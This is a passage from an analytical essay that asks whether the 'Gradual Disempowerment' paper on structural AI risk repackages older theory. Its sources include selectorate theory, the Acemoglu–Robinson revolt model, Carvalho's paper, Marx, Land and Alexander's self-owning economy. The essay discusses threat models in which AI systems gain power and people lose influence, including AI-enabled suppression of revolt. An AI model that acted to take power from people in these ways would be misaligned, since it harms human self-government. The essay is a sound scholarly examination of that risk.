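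Political scientists have used this kind of reasoning before. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that the sovereign territorial state prevailed over other kinds of organisation partly because it standardised things like weights and measures, which helped its economy and so its capacity for war. *Anarchy as Architect* belongs to that tradition and appeared in one of its main journals, but it also belongs to research on structural risk. Dafoe co-wrote the 2019 essay that introduced the term, and Dafoe (2022), an overview of AI governance, has a section on "value erosion", his name for the way competition can push people to give up things they value. Such selection requires neither malice nor malfunction, so any harm it causes meets the definition of structural AI risk.

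The article is therefore both structural-risk research and political science. That makes the charge of repackaging harder to state, because the charge depends on AI researchers being outsiders who take another discipline's ideas. Some of the same people write in both fields, and their article appeared a month before *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Selection among states weakens when competition between them weakens. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two centuries of technology adoption, found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states. If one country became dominant in AI, or if rivals kept an agreement to limit it, the pressure on everyone else might ease. But such an agreement would not help citizens whose ruler had no foreign rivals to fear and simply preferred machines. They would face the problem Tilly described,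 and the remedy would have to come from inside the country.

### After conscription

People in Britain and the United States kept the vote after conscription ended, which suggests they did not have it only because the army needed them. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. It ended conscription in 1973, and 18-year-olds have kept the vote ever since. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, gave women the vote the next year and has been a democracy for more than seventy years.

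The effect may be slow to appear. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, just over a quarter of humanity now lives in a democracy, down from almost half in 2016. But much of that drop probably comes from India's reclassification, and India has never had conscription. Taxes on the rich fit the theory better. The top rate of US income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, and Britain's fell from 83 per cent to 40 per cent in roughly the same period. Governments had other reasons to cut those rates, for example that money had become easier to move abroad. Still, the end of the mass army may have taken from ordinary people some of what they had won with the vote, though not the vote itself.

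Institutional inertia could explain why Britain and the United States kept broad voting rights. Politicians rarely vote to disenfranchise the people who elected them, and parties, courts and careers depend on elections. If so, rights might outlast the need for human labour by decades, but a coup or an emergency could end them, and people would then have little leverage to get them back. Inertia does not explain why the two countries extended the vote, though.

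Another explanation is that these governments still needed their people as workers and taxpayers. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* offers a version of this, in which modern weapons are so expensive that only a political system with wide support can afford enough of them. Its author doubts that this will remain true once states can mass-produce smart weapons. If this continued dependence protected the vote, we can learn little about AI from the end of conscription, because governments lost one reason to listen to citizens but kept a larger one. This explanation suits the disempowerment argument best, but it is suspiciously convenient, since a defender can use it to explain away any surviving right for as long as people have jobs.

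Norms are the third possible explanation. By the 1960s most people in these countries, including most officials, thought that adults were entitled to vote whether or not they served in the military. That belief explains the lower voting age well, and it also explains the case of Costa Rica. If norms alone can secure the vote, it might survive full automation, provided that the people who hold those norms still control the police and the courts and pass their beliefs on. But the norms may depend on conditions that automation would remove. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that modern democracy arose from an unusual set of circumstances that may not last.

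Norms probably deserve more weight than the disempowerment argument gives them, because the vote spread to new groups after the military reason for extending it had weakened or disappeared. It is hard to say how much more, because no democracy has yet stopped needing workers and taxpayers. Costa Rica has remained a democracy without an army, but its government still depends on taxes from people who work.

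## Public choice and the bargain between elites and citizens

Taxpayers and soldiers have influence because the state needs something from them. People can also get their way in politics by organising better than their opponents or by threatening to overthrow the government. Public choice theorists have studied how groups organise, and their work overlaps with claim 5 of the disempowerment argument, that trouble in one system, such as the economy, can spread to another, such as the state. A model of bargaining between elites and citizens covers the threat of overthrow, and it is some of the best evidence for the charge of repackaging.

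### Lobbies, regulators and bureaus

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large ones. A ban on imports might cost 100 million consumers 10 dollars each and bring five manufacturers 150 million dollars each. The consumers would lose 1 billion dollars in total, and the manufacturers would gain only 750 million. But a consumer who campaigns against the ban can save at most 10 dollars for herself, and she saves the same if somebody else does the work. A manufacturer would profit from spending 100 million dollars on lobbying even if the other four spent nothing. Olson thought that large groups organise only if they can compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders don't get, as trade unions often do.

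Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry may want subsidies, but it often prefers rules that keep competitors out. One of his examples was state limits on lorry weights, which benefited the railways.

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, Niskanen (1971) assumed that the head of a government bureau wants a large budget and knows better than the legislature what the bureau's work costs. Suppose each unit of a service costs 6, while the value of a further unit falls steadily from 10 at the start to 6 at the fourth unit and 2 at the eighth. The public gains most from four units, which are worth 32 and cost 24. The bureau presses for eight, which are worth 48 and cost 48, because 48 is the largest budget the legislature will accept.

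Kulveit and colleagues cite none of these three works, but they describe lobbying in similar terms. They mention the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes, and point out that AI companies have an incentive to resist regulation that threatens their future profits. On this point they mostly restate public choice theory, since Olson's calculation about the five manufacturers doesn't depend on whether those firms employ anyone.

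The older theories also make predictions that the paper lacks. Stigler's reasoning implies that established AI companies should welcome any regulation that new competitors can't afford to follow. Niskanen's implies that officials whose budgets depend on the size of their staff should be slow to replace that staff with machines. This could delay automation in government, though perhaps not for long, since officials can also seek bigger budgets to buy computers.

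Automation could also change which groups can lobby. Unions are among the few organisations that combine large numbers of people who each have little money, and they rely on workers sharing an employer. If the jobs disappear, the former members become a scattered group like Olson's consumers. Kulveit and colleagues note that unions lose leverage when AI can do their members' work. Without the union itself, those people would also find it harder to campaign for anything else, including state benefits.

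### Whom a ruler has to please

Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues proposed selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in who rules, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. A military dictator may need a few dozen officers, while an elected president needs millions of voters.

A ruler with 1 billion dollars to spend on staying in power can pay 1 million dollars to each member of a coalition of 1,000. If the coalition has 10 million members, the same money comes to 100 dollars each, and he does better by spending it on hospitals worth 300 dollars to each member. People outside the coalition can use the hospitals too, so they benefit when the ruler needs a large coalition.

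If AI replaced the officers and administrators whom a ruler has to keep loyal, his coalition would shrink and he would have less reason to build hospitals. The disempowerment paper uses much the same reasoning when it claims that controllable AI officials would free governments from relying on human ones. However, selectorate theory mostly takes the size of the coalition from a country's political institutions. It doesn't explain why a ruler needs officers, and the disempowerment argument depends on that explanation.

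### When revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, argue that a rich elite may give other people the vote because citizens without political rights can still strike, riot or, in the extreme, overthrow the elite. The elite can also respond to this threat with repression or with concessions such as redistribution.

Acemoglu (2019) sets out a simple version of the model in *Lecture 8. Institutional Change and Democratization*. The rich receive a share θ of national income. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy's output, and the citizens divide what is left. They get 1 − θ if they don't revolt and 1 − μ if they do, so they gain by revolting when θ is greater than μ. In the table, total output before any revolt is 100.

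| Rich's share (θ) | Share destroyed by revolt (μ) | Citizens' income without revolt | Citizens' income after revolt | Must the elite make concessions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 5 | 10 | Yes |

The first row could describe a society that runs on human labour. In the second row, automation has raised the elite's share to 95 per cent and a revolt would ruin almost everything, so the elite can ignore the citizens. A critic can therefore get the paper's conclusion about states by changing two numbers in a 2006 model.

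The third row has the same extreme inequality but leads to the opposite result. Citizens who earn 5 have very little to lose and would double their income by revolting. As θ approaches 1, citizens gain from revolting unless it would destroy almost the whole economy. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), make the related point that recessions increase the threat of revolt because people have less to give up. People whose work nobody needs could be in that position all the time. Automation that only enriched the elite would therefore strengthen the citizens' threat, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss.

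For the elite to be safe, μ has to rise above θ. That could happen if the machines' owners were able to disable them remotely, so that rebels would capture useless equipment. Automated police and soldiers could also protect the elite, but including them means dropping the assumption that revolts always succeed. Suppose a successful revolt destroys half of output and leaves the citizens with 50, while a failed one leaves them with nothing. If citizens care only about their average income, those who now earn 40 will revolt only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent, while those who earn 5 will revolt if it is above 10 per cent. Real people would want better odds before risking their lives, but the comparison shows how much more effective automated security might have to be once automation has made most people poor.

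Even a credible threat may not win the citizens much. In the third row, the elite can prevent a revolt by raising the citizens' income from 5 to 10, and keep 90. If the economy had meanwhile grown tenfold, the citizens would receive 100, twice what they could have won by revolting in the first row. They would be well off but relatively disempowered, with a tenth of total income. If repression cost the elite less than the concession, it would choose repression. In a working paper, Acemoglu and Robinson found that countries with intermediate inequality redistribute more than very equal or very unequal ones, so rising inequality could either increase or reduce redistribution.

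### Why the elite might grant the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson explain why an elite might share power even when it can pay citizens off. Opportunities to revolt, such as a war or a harvest failure, soon pass, and the elite can then break its promises.

In the first row, a revolt would bring the citizens 50 a year. Suppose the taxes they like best would bring them 55. If they could threaten revolt every year, the elite could pay them 55 every year and keep its power. If they can threaten revolt in only one year in ten, they can expect 55 in those years and 40 in the others. If they count from a year of threat and value each year a tenth less than the one before, they average about 43, which is less than 50, so they revolt. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, because the citizens can then also set the taxes in years without a threat.

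This implies that if automation left most people permanently restless and still able to revolt, the elite could satisfy them with regular payments and would have less need to offer political rights. Citizens would then live somewhat like those of Oman, with good public services and little say in government.

Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned with countries where citizens can already vote, so the important question is whether the elite would take the vote away. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite overthrows a democracy when it expects to gain more than the coup costs. They expect democracies to be less stable when inequality is high and when the elite owns land or other assets that are easy to tax. They also argue that landowners are more willing to use force than industrialists, because turmoil does less harm to land than to businesses that need cooperation in the workplace.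 The owner of an automated data centre would resemble a landowner in both respects, because the data centre is hard to move, which makes it easier to tax, and needs few workers. The theory therefore gives a reason to worry about existing democracies, while the evidence from oil states mostly doesn't.

Kulveit and colleagues describe revolution as the population's last resort and fear that AI surveillance and automated forces will take it away. This argument relies on the same mechanism as the model, whose reasoning still holds when most people have almost no income, so on this point the paper largely applies an existing theory. The simple model does not cover the power to withhold labour, because incomes are fixed and nobody can strike, although strikes do appear in the book's verbal account. The model also has only two groups, both human, so whatever the citizens lose goes to the elite.

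### Carvalho's paper

An economist drew the new conclusion from the old theory at almost the same time. Carvalho (2025) dates the first version of *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* to 29 January, within days of the disempowerment paper. He thanks students in political economy courses he taught at the University of California, Irvine, in 2018 and 2020 for comments on his early thoughts. Neither paper cites the other, which is unsurprising given the dates, and they share only two books in their bibliographies, *Prediction Machines* and *Superintelligence*.

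Carvalho starts from an earlier paper in which Acemoglu and Robinson argue that European elites shared wealth and power to prevent unrest. He writes that unrest threatened the elites' safety and disrupted industrial production. AI could reduce both dangers by helping to suppress dissent and by replacing factory workers. On suppression, he cites *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helped to quell further unrest. This evidence is about protests, which are much easier to suppress than a revolution.

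Carvalho's paper supports the charge of repackaging, since it shows that someone trained in political economy could reach the central conclusion without the literature on AI risk that Kulveit's group drew on. But Carvalho calls his analysis "irregular". His example of the regular kind is *Power and Progress* (2023), in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness. Acemoglu, who helped invent the revolt model, had therefore written a book about AI without predicting anything so extreme, apparently because he thought the technology was too limited. The theory was already available, and Carvalho changed the assumption about how capable AI would become.

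The two papers agree on much of the mechanism. Both argue that institutions have served ordinary people because the powerful depended on those people, and both predict that competition between states will speed up AI development. Both also warn that people may stop acquiring skills. Carvalho gives the example of a program that beat half the entrants in coding competitions and a successor that beat 85 per cent. A student who hears this may decide not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the program might beat 95 per cent of the next cohort without improving. He describes several such feedback loops, so his account is more detailed than that of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but he has no direct evidence that AI has started them.

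Carvalho pays more attention to market power. Once a firm has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI, its AI supplier can raise the price and take most of the profit. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. The power to stop production would also pass from workers to AI companies, and a few dominant suppliers could refuse service to a whole country, which he compares to a national strike.

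Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly while serving people less and less, whereas Carvalho thinks measured output could collapse. In his example, a rich family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or buys groceries, so there are no transactions to count in economic statistics or for the state to tax. The whole economy seems unlikely to end up this way, because even a family with many robots would gain from trading with others that have different resources. Carvalho allows for rich families trading critical resources only among themselves, and the state could at least try to tax those trades.

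They also disagree about who ends up with power. Carvalho begins with an animated story in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States, and suggests that the yogurt stands for the political and economic elite that AI will create. In his worst case, a small group of people live in comfort while the rest are poor or dead. Kulveit and colleagues think power could also pass to AI systems, so their claim is broader and further from the older theory of elites and citizens.

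Carvalho's remedies follow from his fear of concentrated power. He proposes three:

- **Competition policy.** Regulators should limit how much of the economy one person or company controls, as well as its share of a single market. In his example, someone with 51 per cent of a company worth 100 billion dollars uses it to buy controlling stakes in further companies, which do the same. He ends up controlling companies worth 300 billion while being entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits.
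- **Sortition.** Some legislators and minor officials should be chosen at random from the population, as in ancient Athens, so that a narrow elite cannot select them all.
- **Sovereign AI.** Democracies other than the United States should build AI systems of their own, so that they don't depend on American companies for labour and defence.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing AI revenue. They stress international coordination because countries that hold back may fall behind. From their point of view, some of Carvalho's remedies could make matters worse. Competition between AI companies makes AI cheaper, which gives other firms more reason to replace staff, and a separate national AI programme in every rich democracy could intensify the rivalry between states. Carvalho recognises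 part of the problem, writing that capital and labour could still stop depending on each other if AI became cheap and its makers lost their market power.

Both sets of remedies would need to overcome opposition from the people who profit from AI. Carvalho expects the industry to lobby heavily against his competition policy, and thinks citizens may have to rely on a sympathetic faction of the elite or on rivalry between factions. The revolt model suggests that citizens have the best chance of winning durable rights while the elite still fears them, because once the threat has passed, the elite has little reason to keep a promise of future payments.

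## Marx on capital as a process nobody controls

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite gains whatever the citizens lose. Karl Marx doubted that even the elite was in control. He described capital as a process that capitalists must serve to remain capitalists, which makes him the obvious precursor for the claim that people could lose control of the economy without anyone seizing it. But he also thought the process could not run without workers, and the disempowerment argument depends on the possibility that it can.

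### The merchant's £100

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx compares two ways of using money. A farmer sells corn for £3 and spends the money on clothes. He now has what he wanted, so he can stop. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. A merchant buys 2,000 lb of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus a gain. The merchant starts and ends with money, so the trade makes sense only if he ends with more. He then has the same reason to invest the £110 as he had for the £100, so the process has no natural end.

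Marx calls the merchant "capital personified" because he counts as a capitalist only while he keeps reinvesting. In the German original, value becomes an "automatic subject" in this process, which the 1887 English translation weakens to "automatically active character". "Automatic subject" need not mean that money thinks, since the process continues even if this merchant retires to enjoy his £110 and another takes his place.

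Competition explains why so few owners can choose to behave differently. Later in the book, Marx writes that competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist as "external coercive laws". One of his examples is an 1863 petition from 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's. The owners knew that long working hours harmed children and wanted to reduce the harm, but competition prevented them from limiting the hours on their own, so they asked for legislation.

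Kulveit and colleagues describe the same trap for firms that insist on close human oversight of AI. They say disempowerment requires only that people and institutions follow "their local incentives". The potters' petition illustrates this mechanism well if we substitute human oversight for children's hours. On this point the paper restates Marx, or at most applies his argument to a new case.

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy now serves people fairly well, while Marx insists that satisfying wants is never the capitalist's real aim. This is partly a difference of emphasis, since the growers in the coffee example also want to make money. However, Marx thought workers were under compulsion because they need wages, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think workers have influence because employers need them.

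### Postone, Mau and Land

Moishe Postone developed Marx's account of impersonal domination in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). He argued that capitalism, which many Marxists had treated mainly as the rule of one class over another, also subjects everyone to a structure that they sustain through their own work. In Marx's example, power looms halved the time needed to weave a length of cloth, so an hour of an English handloom weaver's work was worth half as much, although nobody had given him an order or taken anything from him. Once everyone has a power loom, the advantage of owning one disappears and the race to produce faster starts again. Postone concluded that replacing private owners with the state would not by itself stop this cycle.

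Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) takes its title from Marx's term for economic pressure that works without violence or persuasion. Capital controls access to the things people need to live, so most people have to sell their labour. If AI ended employers' need for workers, people who own neither land nor tools would still need food and housing but could no longer earn wages to pay for them. Mau's theory therefore helps explain how relative disempowerment could become absolute.

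The British philosopher Nick Land went much further. In essays from the 1990s onwards, he described capitalism as an artificial intelligence that builds itself through markets and uses people as temporary material. In one essay he calls capitalism's history "an invasion from the future". Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, calls Land's *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014) perhaps the most prominent statement of right accelerationism, whose supporters want capitalism to speed up even if it leaves humanity behind.

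Land reaches the most extreme version of the paper's conclusion, in which people become irrelevant, but he does little to show that this is likely and gives no convincing account of how capital would bring it about. Researchers can at least check whether firms that drop human oversight outcompete the rest, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would count for or against Land's idea of an invasion from the future.

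### Alexander and Leggett

Land's ideas reached the disempowerment paper through Scott Alexander, author of the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander opens his essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) by saying that Land "inspired" it, and Kulveit and colleagues cite it for the possibility of AI systems owning themselves. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers include a mother driving her child to football. One by one, algorithms and robots replace the inventor, the workers, the executive and the investors, and each replacement is a sound business decision. Finally, the company sells its batteries only to lorries that carry raw materials for other automated companies.

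Alexander gives a smaller example of how such an economy might sustain itself. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever without selling anything to a person. Critch and Russell's production web, published seven years later, contains a similar loop.

Alexander also raises a good objection to his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve some human want. People would also own the first companies, and through them all the others. He thinks the loop could form only by accident, or because many small errors add up. If each of a hundred layers of companies preserved 99 per cent of the purpose of the layer below it, only 37 per cent of the original purpose would survive. But errors need not add up like this,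 since a company that serves its customers badly may lose them. Alexander did not expect such a future, because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive before anyone could build an economy around it.

Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast* (2021), argues that the dangerous machine may already exist and that it is the corporate market. He gives three reasons why this market maximises the return on capital:

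- Limited liability lets shareholders invest without risking more than their stake, so most of them care only about the return.
- Company law requires managers to put shareholders first, so anyone in the company who pursues other aims risks losing their job.
- Companies with higher returns attract more capital and expand, while the others don't.

Leggett exaggerates the legal duty, since US courts, for example, give directors wide discretion in running a company. His argument from competition is stronger, and it is essentially Marx's. He adds that human welfare and human life have no market value except where they are needed to produce a return. Kulveit and colleagues call this exception implicit alignment. They cite Leggett's paper for its account of corporations, but the exception matters more to their argument, because AI could remove it.

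### Why Marx thought capital needs workers

Marx still had to explain where the merchant's extra £10 comes from. If everyone bought low and sold high, one person's gain would be another's loss. *Capital Volume II* therefore adds production to the circuit. The capitalist buys materials and hires workers, who turn the materials into something worth more than he spent on materials and wages.

Suppose a mill uses up cotton and machinery worth 80 in a week and pays wages of 20. Marx calls the 80 *constant capital* (c), because its value passes into the cloth unchanged. He calls the wages *variable capital* (v). The workers add 40 of new value, so they earn back their wages in the first half of the week and work the second half for the owner. The 20 he keeps is *surplus value* (s). The owner's rate of profit is s/(c + v), which is 20/100, or 20 per cent.

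The table shows what happens when machines replace workers, if the remaining workers still spend half their time working for the owner.

| Machines and materials (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Cutting wages can't keep the owner's rate of profit up. In the third row, the workers add only 2 of new value, so he would make about 2 per cent even if he paid them nothing. With no workers, he would get no surplus value.

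Owners automate anyway, because the first one to do so gains. Suppose the mill's cloth sells for 120, and one owner finds a way to make it for 90, spending 85 on machinery and materials and 5 on wages. He can undercut his rivals at 118 and earn 28, a profit of 31 per cent. When everyone has copied him, the cloth contains less labour and its price falls to 85 + 5 + 5 = 95. Each owner then earns 5 on the same outlay, a profit of less than 6 per cent. As in the disempowerment argument, local incentives have produced a result that nobody wanted, but here it hurts the capitalists too.

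In notebooks from 1857 and 1858, which editors later published as the *Grundrisse*, Marx had considered how this might end. The relevant part is known as *The Fragment on Machines*. Marx did not choose that name, and *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the text, criticizes it because he was describing the replacement of separate machines by an automatic system. In this system, knowledge and skill that once belonged to workers become part of the machinery. People serve as its "conscious linkages", supervising it and preventing interruptions, and the worker "steps to the side of the production process".

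Much of this could describe the staff of a heavily automated company today. Marx also notes that interruptions become more expensive as machinery grows, because idle machines lose value. This suggests that a few workers who can stop a large plant might have considerable power until the plant can run without them. Their power would then rise and collapse, as wages do in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

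But in this passage Marx says direct labour is still "indispensable", even as its role shrinks. He calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it reduces labour time to a minimum while still depending on it as the source of wealth. Once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, production for exchange "breaks down". Capital thus "works towards its own dissolution", and the workers can take over what it has built.

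Marx therefore addressed something close to the case in the third test of repackaging, but he expected capitalism to collapse as it ran out of labour to exploit, while Kulveit and colleagues fear an economy that keeps growing without people. Because these predictions are opposite, the argument fails the second test.

### What if he was wrong about labour?

Most economists reject the theory that labour is the only source of value, and the falling rate of profit is controversial even among Marxists. The mill example leaves out that machines and materials also become cheaper when every industry automates. The economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if real wages stay the same, a new method that lowers a firm's costs at current prices cannot reduce the general rate of profit once prices have adjusted. Some Marxists dispute his assumptions, but automation does not have to reduce profits as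 it does in the table.

Alexander's two companies raise a more basic difficulty. Suppose robots built from 100 tonnes of steel produce 110 tonnes before they wear out. Their owner can build more robots from the extra steel, and the loop grows by 10 per cent each time without any workers. The steel and the robots are eventually worth nothing when measured in labour, because no person made them. The formula s/(c + v) then becomes zero divided by zero, so it cannot be used to determine whether the loop can continue. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made much the same point in 1898, when he imagined machines doing all the work and found there could still be profit.

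David Ricardo, whose economics Marx built on, came even closer than Marx to the fear of absolute disempowerment. In an 1821 letter, he wrote that if machines could do all the work, nobody would be entitled to consume anything unless they owned capital or could buy or hire a machine. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, a Marxist and Ricardian analysis, finds that Ricardo considered unemployment caused by machines a much greater threat within capitalism than Marx did. A critic looking for the oldest version of the economic claim should therefore start with Ricardo, who did not expect the system to destroy itself.

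A Marxist could reply that an economy of robots trading steel is no longer capitalism, since it has no wages and no surplus value. That may be right, but people could still lose their land and income to such an economy, so whether capitalism survives full automation is a separate question from whether people keep any influence.

### Could an AI produce value?

Marxists have argued about this case for some time. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, in *Inhuman Power* (2019), expect AI to become part of the infrastructure of the whole economy, as railways and electricity did. According to Khreiche, they think the aim of developing AI is to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". They argue that other writers on the left underestimate what AI may be able to do because they dwell on the people who still clean data and maintain supposedly automatic systems.

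In their most radical chapter, on AGI, they use research on animals and machine learning to challenge Marx's assumption that human work is special. If a machine could do everything a worker does, perhaps it could also produce surplus value. Capital could then exploit machines and would not run out of labour, and humanity might end up as "outdated hardware".

*Inhuman Power* is the best evidence for a Marxist version of the charge. It described an economy that no longer needs people six years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, and based that argument on competition and profit. But the argument requires dropping an assumption that Marx held, so the book extends his theory. A critic can say that later Marxists, though not Marx himself, anticipated the economic part of the disempowerment argument.

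Other Marxists defend the assumption. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift*, a comment on an earlier paper by Kjøsen about androids, repeats the orthodox position that robots are "dead labour", the product of past work, and that only living workers generate surplus value. Wright (2021) tries to explain why in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, arguing that people have general powers to change how things work, while each machine has only particular ones. In a reply to critics in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, he applies this to robot taxi drivers that can spot new market opportunities. He thinks people would still be needed to upgrade the robots or replace them with a better form of transport.

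Wright's argument depends on what machines can't do, so it would fail for an AI that could design the next form of transport by itself. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also objects that the argument misrepresents Marx, who treated value as a specific economic concept. He never explained it by human creativity, and he mocked the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power".

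If value depends on economic relations, an AI's abilities may matter less than whether a company owns it. An AI that belongs to a company would count as machinery however clever it was, while one that sold its work for wages might count as a worker. Suppose two companies use identical AIs to make identical goods and replace the same number of people, but one owns its AI and the other hires an AI that owns itself. The hired AI might be the only one that produces surplus value, so a dispute about value can depend on a distinction that makes little difference to the people replaced.

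Cockshott and Renaud (2016) defend the special role of labour partly on empirical grounds. They compare labour with other possible sources of value and conclude that labour matches prices best. They also explain why machines could replace horses, and argue that human labour remains important. But any match between labour and prices comes from economies in which people do most of the work, so it can't show how prices would behave in an economy without human workers.

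More recent Marxian writing on AI is mostly about the work that goes into it. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Vectors for Workers*, builds on what he calls the labour theory of automation, which has a basis in the *Grundrisse*. Marx writes there that the division of labour makes each person's task increasingly mechanical until a machine can take it over. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, describes how AI consumes energy, water, minerals and unpaid work, and dismisses as propaganda the claim that companies might reach AGI by building ever larger systems. If he is right, capital will still depend on people and the worst scenarios won't occur. But that is a forecast about technology, and we can't use Marx's theory of value to judge whether it is correct.

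### Taking over the machines

Marx wanted workers to "appropriate their own surplus labour", which means owning the machinery together and using it to shorten everyone's working day. Real wealth would then be free time. Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve people's influence, for example by subsidising human participation in key sectors, keeping law and science understandable to people, and developing AI delegates to represent them. From Marx's point of view, paying people to do work a machine could do would prolong the dependence he hoped to end. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people might easily lose their free time if nobody needed anything from them.

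Collective ownership would solve the coffee drinkers' problem by giving them part of the machines' income even if they had no jobs. But somebody has to manage the shared property, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which distributes the wealth from AI gains power over its citizens. Postone's point also applies, because a country that used its publicly owned machines to maximise leisure might fall behind one that used them to build more machines.

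Marx's solution also has a timing problem. He expected workers to take over the factories because they ran them and could stop them, so the takeover has to happen while the factories still need workers. He also expected capitalism's own crises to help. If the economy can run without human labour, the crisis he predicted may never come, and workers would have lost the power to force a change.

Dyer-Witheford and colleagues conclude that a basic income and better planning would not be enough. Khreiche reports that they see more promise in radical ecological socialism and in movements to shrink or slow the economy. Slowing down has the same difficulty as limiting children's hours in the potteries. Parliament was able to extend the Factory Acts to the potteries in 1864 because it governed every potter in Staffordshire, but no legislature governs all the companies and states competing to develop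 AI.

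## The culture industry, the attention economy and cultural evolution

Marx's capitalists need buyers, so they care what people want. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two German Marxists who spent the Second World War in the United States, argued that businesses had learned to produce the wants as well as the goods. If they were right, people were already losing control of their culture in the 1940s, without any AI. The disempowerment paper makes a similar-sounding claim about culture, but bases it on a theory that treats ideas somewhat like genes, which leads to a concern that Horkheimer and Adorno did not have.

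### Wants made to order

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Horkheimer and Adorno argued that film studios and radio networks had partly created the public taste they said they were serving. People who hear only hit songs built on one pattern come to ask for more of them, and people worn out by their jobs want entertainment that takes no effort. The companies then vary the details, much as a carmaker sells nearly the same car in several trims, so that everyone finds something that seems meant for them.

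This is a problem for how Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment", because a culture industry that first created a craving and then fed it would be giving people what they want. In a footnote, they accept that culture may largely determine preferences but say one can still study how it affects people's welfare. That is reasonable, but welfare is a different standard from wants, and somebody has to decide what counts as welfare. Horkheimer and Adorno had the same difficulty, and critics have long accused them of passing off their own tastes as a theory.

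Writers on the attention economy ask what media companies are paid for. Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so abundant information makes attention scarce. He was mainly advising organisations on how to filter what reaches their managers. Dallas Smythe, a Canadian Marxist, argued in 1977 that a commercial broadcaster's real product is its audience, which it sells to advertisers. He compared the programmes to the free lunch a bar offers to attract drinkers. Tim Wu's *The Attention Merchants* (2016) traces the business back to Benjamin Day, who in 1833 sold his New York newspaper for one cent when rivals charged six, and made his money from advertising. Two years later the paper published a false story that an astronomer had seen winged people on the moon.

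Suppose advertisers pay a website one cent for each minute a visitor stays. The site can show a five-minute film that visitors are glad to have watched, or a quarrel that keeps them watching for 20 minutes and leaves them annoyed with themselves. The quarrel earns four times as much, and the visitors' regret doesn't reduce the site's revenue unless they stop coming back.

Some of what Kulveit and colleagues write could have come from Wu. They write that recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that AI could find people's psychological weaknesses faster. They also expect people to turn to AI companions, because few of us can get limitless affection and patience from other people. On these points they apply an older criticism to a more powerful technology, though their discussion of culture doesn't mention the culture industry, Smythe or Wu.

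Kulveit and colleagues miss an implication of Smythe's account. Advertisers pay for an audience because it has money to spend. If people lost their wages and nothing replaced them, their attention would be worth little, and companies would have less reason to capture it. The worst manipulation should therefore come while people still have money or votes. Yet the most extreme outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe include a world in which irresistible content exploits human energy for AI systems' purposes. They don't explain what those systems would need human energy for.

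### Ideas and their hosts

The paper's main argument about culture comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) helped found the study of cultural evolution. People copy beliefs and habits from parents, teachers, friends and celebrities. What they copy most becomes more common, whether or not it benefits them. In Boyd and Richerson's example, people who put off having children in order to study often get influential jobs, and others imitate them. A preference for small families can spread this way even though the people who hold it have fewer children.

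The spread of harmful ideas and customs is limited, because an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, and groups with ruinous customs lose to other groups or copy those groups. Kulveit and colleagues call this a guardrail and admit that it is far from perfect. It can also be very slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a custom that helps a group would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the extinction of rival groups.

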